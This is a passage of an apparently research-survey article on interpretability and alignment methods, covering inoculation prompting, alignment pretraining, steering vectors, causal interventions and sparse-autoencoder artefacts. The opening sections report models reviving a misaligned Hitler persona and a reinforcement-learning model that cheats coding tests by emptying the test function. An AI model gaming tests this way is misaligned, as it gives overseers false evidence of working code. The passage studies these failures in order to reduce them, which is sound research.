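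However, the models can often still produce the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, none of the models did so without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was included again. With a different inoculation prompt, misaligned answers fell only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate again.

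Whether a prompt brings the behaviour back seems to depend more on the activations it produces than on its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to revive a behaviour if they produced activations similar to those produced by the inoculated training examples. Activation similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than text similarity did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

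Inoculation also worked poorly in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, in which a model could pass coding tests by replacing the test function with an empty one. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42–55% of answers, depending on the system prompt, and inoculation reduced this only to 23–45%. A version of the penalty for changing the default persona reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. Reinforcement learning can only reward exploits that the model tries. An inoculation prompt that asks for cheating may therefore help the model discover them, while the penalty discourages it from trying them.

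### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

All these methods begin with a model that has already learned its characters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text about AI in the pretraining data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text, one on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

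They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. One set of questions, based on articles, covered situations like those in the artificial documents. A second set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
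|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped as much on the textbook questions, which are the fairer test, but the bad examples had no effect there. This is much stronger evidence than the ranking of web documents, because Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text and trained new models. However, they trained each version only once, and choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

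The benefit lasted through identical post-training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly.

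Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later narrow fine-tuning. This may be because the models could still represent a badly behaved character, and fine-tuning selected it over the well-behaved default. That explanation is a guess, since the study measured the models' choices and not their features. Repeating Vetter and colleagues' feature comparison on Tice and colleagues' published models would show whether the good examples changed the persona features themselves or only which ones the assistant uses.

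## Does a clear representation show that the model relies on it?

A structure can stand out in a model's activations because it matters to the output, or because training happened to make it large. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated these possibilities by training small networks to compute two properties of the same input equally well. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, A. The hard property was whether the sum of four other entries was odd:

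$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (B + C + D + E) \bmod 2$$

The networks learned both perfectly, even for inputs they hadn't seen in training. Their last layer read both properties from the same activations, using a weighted sum for each. The researchers measured how much of the variation in those activations each property explained:

$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) - \hat\phi_f(I)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I)\rVert^2}$$

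Here φ(I) is the activation for input I minus the average activation, and $\hat\phi_f(I)$ is the best linear prediction of φ(I) from the property's value alone. The easy property explained over 50% of the variation, and the hard one about 5%.

This gap need not affect the network's output. Variance scales with the square of the distance between the two groups of activations, so ten times the variance means only about three times the distance. The output layer can make up for the smaller distance with weights about three times as large.

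### Why easy features take up more room

Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first. A linear probe could read the easy property with at least 98% accuracy even before training. The easy property's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard property. When the researchers taught the network the hard property first, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated.

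A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1. The table shows two pairs of intermediate results that a network could use to compute it.

| X, Y | X or Y | X and Y | X without Y | Y without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
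| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A network can compute XOR by subtracting "X and Y" from "X or Y", or by adding "X without Y" and "Y without X". If it stores the two values used in the first method, only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical activations. If it stores those used in the second, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) do. No function can convert one network's activations into the other's, because each loses information that the other keeps. In both networks, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in the activations, even though they are used only to compute XOR.

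Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated their measurement on a larger set of hard features, counting all the variance from any combination of the relevant entries. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together but disappeared when it learned the hard feature first, so the two causes together account for the gap.

Features also take up more variance in a model's representations when they are more common in the training data or when a transformer has to output them earlier in a sequence. These biases appeared across several architectures and optimizers, though some combinations weakened or reversed them.

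### Effects on common analyses

Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance, so it picks up the easy feature. In the first two components, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy property, with almost no sign of the hard one.

Comparing which inputs two networks treat as similar can be misleading too. By this measure, a network that computed both an easy and a hard property looked very much like one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks even resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

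In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain why different models seem to converge, as proposed in the Platonic representation hypothesis. The models may agree mainly on easy features. Alternatively, real constraints may limit which representations networks can learn and use efficiently.

The networks do use the easy feature, but researchers could wrongly conclude that they do nothing else. Ignoring variance wouldn't help, because a network with two yes-or-no outputs has at most two directions that directly affect them, and much of the rest is noise. Interventions don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers usually choose what to change by looking for strong signals. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making the one under test look like the only one.

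### Calculating with encrypted numbers

In principle, a system can calculate with information that no simple readout would find. Lampinen and colleagues use the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process secret data without decrypting it. In a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, the key is a large odd number p, and the encrypted form of a bit m is

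$$c = m + 2r + pq$$

where r is a small random number and q is a large one. Anyone who knows p can divide c by p and check whether the remainder is odd.

Suppose p is 101. The bit 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and the bit 0 might become 0 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,216. Adding these numbers gives 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the sum stands for 1, the XOR of the two bits. Multiplying the same numbers gives 868,224, which leaves a remainder of 28. This remainder is even, so the product stands for 0, the AND of the two bits.

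Any calculation on bits can be built from these two operations, though full schemes need extra steps to stop the remainders from outgrowing the key. All four numbers in the example are even, so someone without the key can't learn anything about the bits from their last digits. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that neural networks work like this. Encrypted calculation is slow, and similar practical drawbacks may lead networks to use simpler formats.

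### Adding months in base 10

Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in language models and also tested whether the circles affect the models' answers. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with positions on the weekday circle, and the output changed to match. The model's later layers can therefore decode a day from its position on the circle. But this doesn't show that the model gets from Monday to Thursday by moving around the circle.

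*Arithmetic in the Wild* tested how Llama-3.1-8B works out such answers. The researchers swapped part of an activation between two questions. If $h_o$ is the activation for the question the model is answering and $h_c$ is the activation for another question, the new activation is

$$h = h_o + RR^\top(h_c - h_o)$$

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors, so the swap changes only the part of the activation within the subspace they span. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts R until the swap has the effect that a proposed calculation predicts. For instance, replacing the month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should change the answer to December.

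At the last token, the researchers could swap the starting month with over 95% success until just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. After that, success fell by about 80 percentage points and swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly, so the model seems to combine the month and the number at that point. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

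The same step happened at the same place in ordinary addition, so the researchers swapped activations between the two tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It also represented the sums 9 and 21 differently, although both correspond to September and would share a point on a circle of months.

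The model often answered wrongly when the sum was large, as in "twenty months after October". But in 63% of the swaps from such questions into addition problems, the output was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The addition does involve circles, but they represent remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, the same remainders that Fu and colleagues could read from number embeddings. A sum of 14, for example, has a position for "even" on one circle and a position for "ends in 4" on another. The researchers traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

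The model may still use the circle of months to look up that August is the eighth month, which would fit Engels and colleagues' result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* doesn't establish how the model converts 14 to February, and it covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

### Counting characters to break lines

A model predicting line breaks in fixed-width text has to know how many characters the current line already contains. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve shaped roughly like a helix. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of its coordinates move around a loop as the count rises, and a third increases almost steadily.

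When Todd and colleagues removed the three leading components that contain the curve, the model placed line breaks much less accurately. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses something in that subspace, although random directions are a weak comparison here, as they were in Nadaf's experiment.

They then trained the model to make its geometry more regular, without rewarding correct answers. For questions about months, the loss pulled the average activation for each number towards its ideal place on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For line breaks, it pulled the averages towards an ideal helix. The table compares the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. It also shows the effect of copying only the improved geometry into the original model.

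| | Original model | Fine-tuned on answers | Trained on geometry | Improved geometry copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about months | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Average error in line breaks (characters) | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

Training on the geometry clearly improved the answers, which Todd and colleagues take as support for the earlier accounts of how the model does these tasks. But copying the geometry produced almost none of this improvement, so most of it must depend on other changes that the training caused. In the task about months, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. One possible explanation is that the probes found directions that contain the information but differ slightly from the ones that later layers use, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiment with hidden Markov models.

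### Steering along curves

If activations lie on a curve, steering in a straight line takes them off it. When weekdays are arranged in a circle, a straight line between two nearly opposite days passes close to the centre, which is about equally far from all seven. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for each answer and steered along that curve.

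Steering from Monday to Thursday along the curve changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. With straight-line steering, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Across tasks on weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than straight-line steering did.

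They also worked backwards from a natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

These experiments took place at layer 28 of 32, well after the addition at layer 18. They show that position on the curve controls the answer, but not that the model finds the answer by moving along the curve. Some agreement between activations and outputs would also be expected this close to the output layer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only outputs, and they leave the intermediate steps of a calculation to future work.

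In one of their tests, they assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. The activations formed a curved sheet, and steering along one axis of the sheet moved the predicted word across the grid without moving it up or down. The words were arranged this way only in the prompt, so their co-occurrence in the training text can't explain the geometry. Training must have given the model a general way to build such geometry from a prompt.

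It is less clear how well this approach works for concepts without a known shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best steering direction for traits such as power-seeking and sadness in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct differs from one region of the activations to another. Curved steering helped most where the curvature was high. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the paths without labelled averages or a known order.

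### When an intervention creates a new route

Even a successful intervention may not reveal how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text and that happens to produce the expected answer. The paper proposes penalizing unnatural activations, but this has only been shown to work in simple settings. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that measuring how unusual an activation is doesn't distinguish the harmless cases from the misleading ones.

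Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman, but later layers don't use it to choose a verb. The second determines the verb. Negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". "The man" gives (−1, −0.2) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.2), so both get "is" even though the first coordinate clearly separates them.

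Suppose we now replace the component of the activation for "the man" along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the same component from "the woman". The activation for "the woman" minus the activation for "the man" is (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the activation for "the man" gives (0, 0.8), which changes the verb to "are". The intervention itself created this link between gender and the verb, although the result makes it look as though gender determines whether the verb is plural.

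*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) produced this false link between gender and plural verbs in the language model Pythia-1B. It also studied a more plausible feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Changing the carry should turn the answer from 91 into 81, and the paper found a two-dimensional subspace where this worked. But removing that subspace only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but such a small drop suggests that the model doesn't normally use this subspace to carry. If it adds using remainders, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* found, it may not need a separate carried 1.

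Researchers disagree about when such results are misleading. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that interventions give an illusion of understanding when they rely on directions that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues propose checking instead whether the intervention joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the model. In their false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output, while in the genuine case, subject-verb agreement, the two could line up.

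### Matching a network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal framework for claims about which algorithm a network implements. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task meets this requirement for any network that solves it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

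The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that at every layer some activation can produce each possible output. The first means that an activation identifies the whole input. A complicated enough mapping could therefore look up the input, compute what the algorithm would answer after a change, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, even if the network does not carry out the algorithm itself.

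In practice, such mappings were easy to learn. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Anna". Pythia models with random weights couldn't do this task, but with flexible nonlinear mappings they still matched an algorithm for it almost perfectly. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

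The learned mapping that produced the perfect matches failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing a mapping on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches.

### Limiting the mappings

The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear ones when there is reason to believe the features are linear, but they see no general way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can use clearly nonlinear representations, though nobody had yet demonstrated a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The circle of months isn't an exception, because it lies in a plane that a linear mapping can isolate.

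Wurgaft and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to natural activations before testing any intervention. Because the fit doesn't use the interventions' effects, there is less freedom to invent a match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter definition, allowing only linear mappings that never lengthen a vector and so can't amplify a weak signal.

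Requiring a mapping to be linear, or limiting how much it can lengthen a vector, does not rule out false features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that invertible linear mappings can produce false features like the one linking gender to verbs. They also proved a version of this result for rotations, which never lengthen a vector, under stricter conditions.

Other kinds of evidence can make up for this. The account of month arithmetic predicted what would happen on a different task, and probes trained only on addition could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. A mapping that merely exploited a coincidence in one task would be less likely to work on the others. The researchers also showed that the model needs the 28 neurons, a test that the carried 1 failed. However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size to steer the answers, so the steering evidence comes from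 activations far outside the normal range.

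## Can properties that occur together in training be separated inside a model?

Researchers often find a direction for a property by subtracting averages. For French, they might average a model's activations over a set of French texts and subtract the average over a set of English ones. The result reflects every difference between the two sets, a problem statisticians call confounding. If most of the French texts are recipes and few of the English ones are, the "French" direction will partly be a direction for cooking.

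### How a second property gets into a direction

Suppose an activation encodes two properties, each of which is present (1) or absent (0):

$$h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2$$

Here $z_1$ stands for French and $z_2$ for cooking, and each has its own vector. The average over the French texts is $w_1$ plus $w_2$ times the share of them that are about cooking. The average over the English texts contains only the cooking part. The difference of means is therefore

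$$w_1 + \big[P(z_2{=}1 \mid z_1{=}1) - P(z_2{=}1 \mid z_1{=}0)\big]\, w_2$$

One way to find a direction for French is to subtract a model's mean activation on English texts from its mean activation on French texts. Suppose French adds $w_1$ to the activations and cooking adds $w_2$. If 90% of the French texts and 20% of the English ones are about cooking, the difference is $w_1 + 0.7\,w_2$. Steering with it makes the output both more French and more about food. Collecting more texts in the same proportions doesn't help, because the 0.7 doesn't depend on the number of texts.

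The extra term disappears when both sets contain the same share of cooking texts. It also disappears with minimal pairs, such as a recipe and its translation, because the cooking part cancels within each pair. Comparing French recipes only with English recipes, and other French texts only with other English texts, also works, since each comparison gives $w_1$.

When matched pairs are unavailable, researchers often take the average over the texts with the property and subtract the average over all the texts, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This doesn't remove the confounding. If a share p of the texts is French, the result for French is exactly 1 − p times the difference between the French and non-French means, so it points in the same direction as that difference.

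Random labelling errors do less harm. Swapping the labels of a random tenth of the texts in each of two equal sets multiplies the difference by 0.8 and leaves its direction unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) similarly found that mislabelled examples did not systematically turn the steering direction in language models, while adding examples of a second behaviour did.

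Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much steering worsens when a concept is confounded with topic. They made steering vectors for ten concepts from two sets of texts, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its texts from a single group of topics. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The skewed texts lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vectors made from them had an average cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing that direction from the vectors raised the score to 0.583.

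Deleting a confounding property requires knowing what it is, and can also remove part of the wanted property. If the wanted property's direction $w_1$ has a cosine of 0.9 with the confounding property's direction $w_2$, deleting everything along $w_2$ leaves 44% of the length of $w_1$. Correlated features tend to share directions when a model has few dimensions for its features, so deletion may remove the most from the properties that most need separating.

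Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need topic labels. It keeps only the directions in which activations for the target concept vary more than those for the other concepts, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed texts. The method works if the texts for the other concepts also vary in topic. If only the target's texts varied in topic, the method would keep the topic as part of the concept.

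*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

### When no data can separate two properties

If two properties, represented by the vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, always occur together, every activation is either zero or $w_1 + w_2$. Adding any vector to $w_1$ and subtracting it from $w_2$ leaves this sum unchanged, so no analysis of those activations can recover the two vectors.

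Nested categories are less of a problem. Every owl is a bird, so nobody can collect texts about owls that aren't birds. But comparing other birds with non-birds gives the vector for birds, and comparing owls with other birds gives the vector for owls. This assumes that the effects of the two properties add up, and testing that would require the missing combination, owls that aren't birds.

Sometimes the task makes two properties occur together. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that had to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On contradictory pairs, a model succeeds when it outputs "contradiction" and typically fails by outputting "entailment". Subtracting the mean representation of failures from that of successes therefore gives a direction that favors the label "contradiction", whether or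 not it also reflects reasoning. Using the first principal component instead of the difference of means didn't help. The paper suggests balancing the two answers across successes and failures, or swapping the labels in the prompt.

For other properties, there may be no new examples that separate them. Common misconceptions are widely believed but false, so they can separate truth from popular belief, unless the model has learned those misconceptions as true.

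### Has the model merged them, or only the measurement?

If researchers find a direction that mixes French and cooking, the model may still represent the two separately, and the researchers' data or method may have combined them. Or the model itself may have merged them, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did with features that were always active together.

Texts with only one of the properties can distinguish these cases. Measured from texts with neither property, French football reports should have the average activation $w_1$ and English recipes $w_2$ if the model keeps the properties apart. If it has merged them into a single vector, both should have that same vector. Researchers could therefore:

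1. Collect texts with all four combinations of the properties, matched in length and style.
2. Train a probe to tell French-only texts from cooking-only texts, and test it on new texts.
3. If the probe works, add $w_1$ alone to the model's activations and check whether French words become more likely without food words doing so.

If even a flexible probe stays at chance in every layer, that is good evidence that the model has merged the properties. A successful probe shows that the activations distinguish the properties, and the third step shows whether later layers can respond to one without the other. A model can also partly merge two properties. For example, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 still differ by a vector of length about 0.45, which a probe might detect.

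Balanced texts can also reveal a mixture that the model itself produces by inferring one property from another. Suppose nearly all the French text in a model's training data was recipes. When the model reads a French football report, it might still predict food words. The activation would then contain some of $w_2$ even though the report has nothing to do with cooking.

The same design could clarify Nadaf's experiment, in which deleting a persona subspace eliminated both broad misalignment and bad advice. Kind and cruel speakers would each give both good and bad advice. If bad advice from a kind but ignorant speaker doesn't activate the subspace, the subspace probably represents character more than the quality of the advice.

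### Absorption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled text, but correlated features can distort what they learn. An SAE has one unit for each direction in its dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a unit in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on many such words but not on "short", which activated a separate unit.

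The penalty on total strength explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one. On the word "short", separate units for the two directions would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single unit that combines both directions needs a strength of only 1.41 and reconstructs the activation equally well. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by keeping the "starts with S" unit off on this word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

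The model itself still had the information. Setting the "short" unit to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other unit. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that unit. The SAE had moved the first-letter information into the "short" unit, so anyone using the "starts with S" unit as a detector would miss "short" without knowing it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

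A broad unit can also replace narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one unit for fruit becomes cheaper than separate units for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k of these are active together, and leaving out what is specific to each adds α² to the error. With a penalty of λ for every active unit, separate units cost kλ and the shared unit costs λ + kα². The shared unit is cheaper when

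$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.

### Hedging when an SAE has too few units

Training an SAE to reconstruct its input can make it mix features even without a sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on two perpendicular features of length one. The first was active in 25% of all examples, and the second was active in 5%, always alongside the first. The direction the unit learned included the second feature at about a quarter of the strength of the first.

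A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Leaving out the SAE's constant vector, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the table that shows how often each pair of features is active together:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

This eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24). A unit that represents this mixture has an average squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a unit that represents only the first feature. The mixed unit is a worse detector but gives a better reconstruction. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit gave the second feature a negative weight.

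| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Penalty on active units | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Gets worse with | More units | Fewer units |

To detect hedging in SAEs for real models, the researchers added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old unit had contained part of a feature that a new unit now represented, the old unit's direction should move as it lost that part. They subtracted the movement expected by chance and compared the result with that of an SAE trained for the same length of time without new units. Hedging fell as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 units, but it never reached zero. In one case, a new unit responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old unit that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

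Allowing too few units to be active at once has a similar effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used 50 artificial features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to five active units learned mixtures of features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Choosing the SAE with the lowest error would therefore reject the correct one.

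*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Linear probes trained with labels detected the most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect, while the best SAEs scored about 0.88. The activations therefore separated much of what the SAEs mixed together. The SAEs had only 4,096 units, which makes hedging likely, but the researchers chose this number because language models probably also have more features than their SAEs have units.

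Hedging follows the same arithmetic as Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, so an SAE unit could be mixed because the model has too few dimensions or because the SAE has too few units.

### Curves split into pieces

A circle such as the one for months creates a different problem, because the penalty on total strength favours many narrow units over a few that describe the whole circle. The circle's two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, are uncorrelated but not independent, since their squares always add up to 1. An SAE could represent the circle with four units pointing along the positive and negative axes, as strengths can't be negative. On a circle of radius 1, the total strength needed would average 1.27. With 24 evenly spaced units, each point lies close to one of them, and the average falls to 1.006.

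Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how five types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) represent concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs spread the curves for days, years, colours and other concepts over many overlapping units, far more than the curves' dimensions required. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some units that responded to years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

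An SAE can have separate units for Tuesday and Wednesday even if the model represents both as positions on one circle, so separate units don't show that the model keeps two features apart. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping units according to which ones were active together or excluded each other, but grouping units with similar directions didn't work.

Splitting could also use up units that would otherwise represent rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simulation in which an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features, because a single common curve took most of the units. In the paper's small SAEs, extra units soon stopped helping when the distance from the centre also varied. It is unknown whether splitting uses up units this way in real models.

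### What equal predictions guarantee

Another approach asks how much of a model's internal structure follows from its predictions alone. Such results are called identifiability theorems. Suppose two models have final activations of length d and give every token the same probability after every possible text. The log-odds of two tokens equal the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their output vectors. Choose d such differences for the first model and make them the columns of a matrix U, and let U′ contain the same differences for the second model. Then

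$$U^\top h = U'^\top h' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h' = (U'^\top)^{-1}U^\top h$$

so one invertible matrix converts the first model's final activations into the second's. This requires the diversity condition: the first model's activations and its output-vector differences must each span all d dimensions.

An invertible matrix never maps two different directions onto the same one, so if one model has separate directions for French and cooking in its final activations, the other must too. A linear probe that works on one model can also be converted to work on the other. But the matrix can change lengths and angles, so the two directions could be perpendicular in one model and nearly parallel in the other.

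*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this to models of different widths and models that fail the diversity condition. The matrix then connects only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions, and the other parts can differ in any way. The paper also shows that certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a weighted sum of one model's activations for a text gives the log-odds that the model would answer "yes" if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. If the sum uses only the parts of the activations that affect predictions, every model with the same predictions has such a sum. The theorem doesn't show that any model has this property.

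All these results require exactly equal predictions and a shared vocabulary, and they cover only the last activation, so the middle layers could still differ. The theorems also can't show which part of the activation corresponds to a human concept.

Two models can make nearly equal predictions without having similar activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while no linear map connects their activations. They found a similar effect in image classifiers with about equal performance. Large changes in the log-odds of unlikely tokens can have little effect on the divergence. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.998 and two wrong ones 0.0019 and 0.0001. Swapping the wrong tokens' probabilities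 changes the predictions by a divergence of only 0.005, but it reverses their log-odds from 2.9 to −2.9. The paper also defines a stricter distance, based on log-odds, for which close predictions do imply similar activations. In its artificial tests, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

Real models often look more alike than the theorems require. Plots of principal components often show parallel differences between related words, even though large distortions could hide this pattern without changing the predictions. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours simpler solutions.

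### Comparing the evidence

If many models have similar directions for French and cooking, researchers can study the overlap in three ways.

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same structure in many models | Does it depend on a particular model or training run? | What in training caused it, and whether the models use it |
| Changes to activations | What can the structure do in the finished model? | What in training caused it |
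| Retraining on altered text | Did this part of the text cause it? | What the structure does in the computation |

Agreement across models is the easiest evidence to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because the models may share training text, an output layer and much of their architecture, any of which could produce the overlap. The measurement method can also produce it. Researchers who use the same confounded texts or the same kind of SAE on ten models may find the same false mixture of properties in all ten.

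Changing a model's activations gives direct evidence about the trained model, provided that researchers measure both properties. If adding a "French" vector makes French words more likely, the vector could still represent cooking as well, and only a test on food words would reveal that. Even a vector that represents only French can act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Very flexible mappings between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can also make the network appear to match almost any algorithm.

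Only retraining a model on changed text can show how the change affects the model's internal structure. Chen and colleagues did this with small models in their experiments on induction heads. The month-deletion experiment changed only a table of co-occurrences, so it can't show this. Retraining can still mislead if the new text also differs from the original in unintended ways, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

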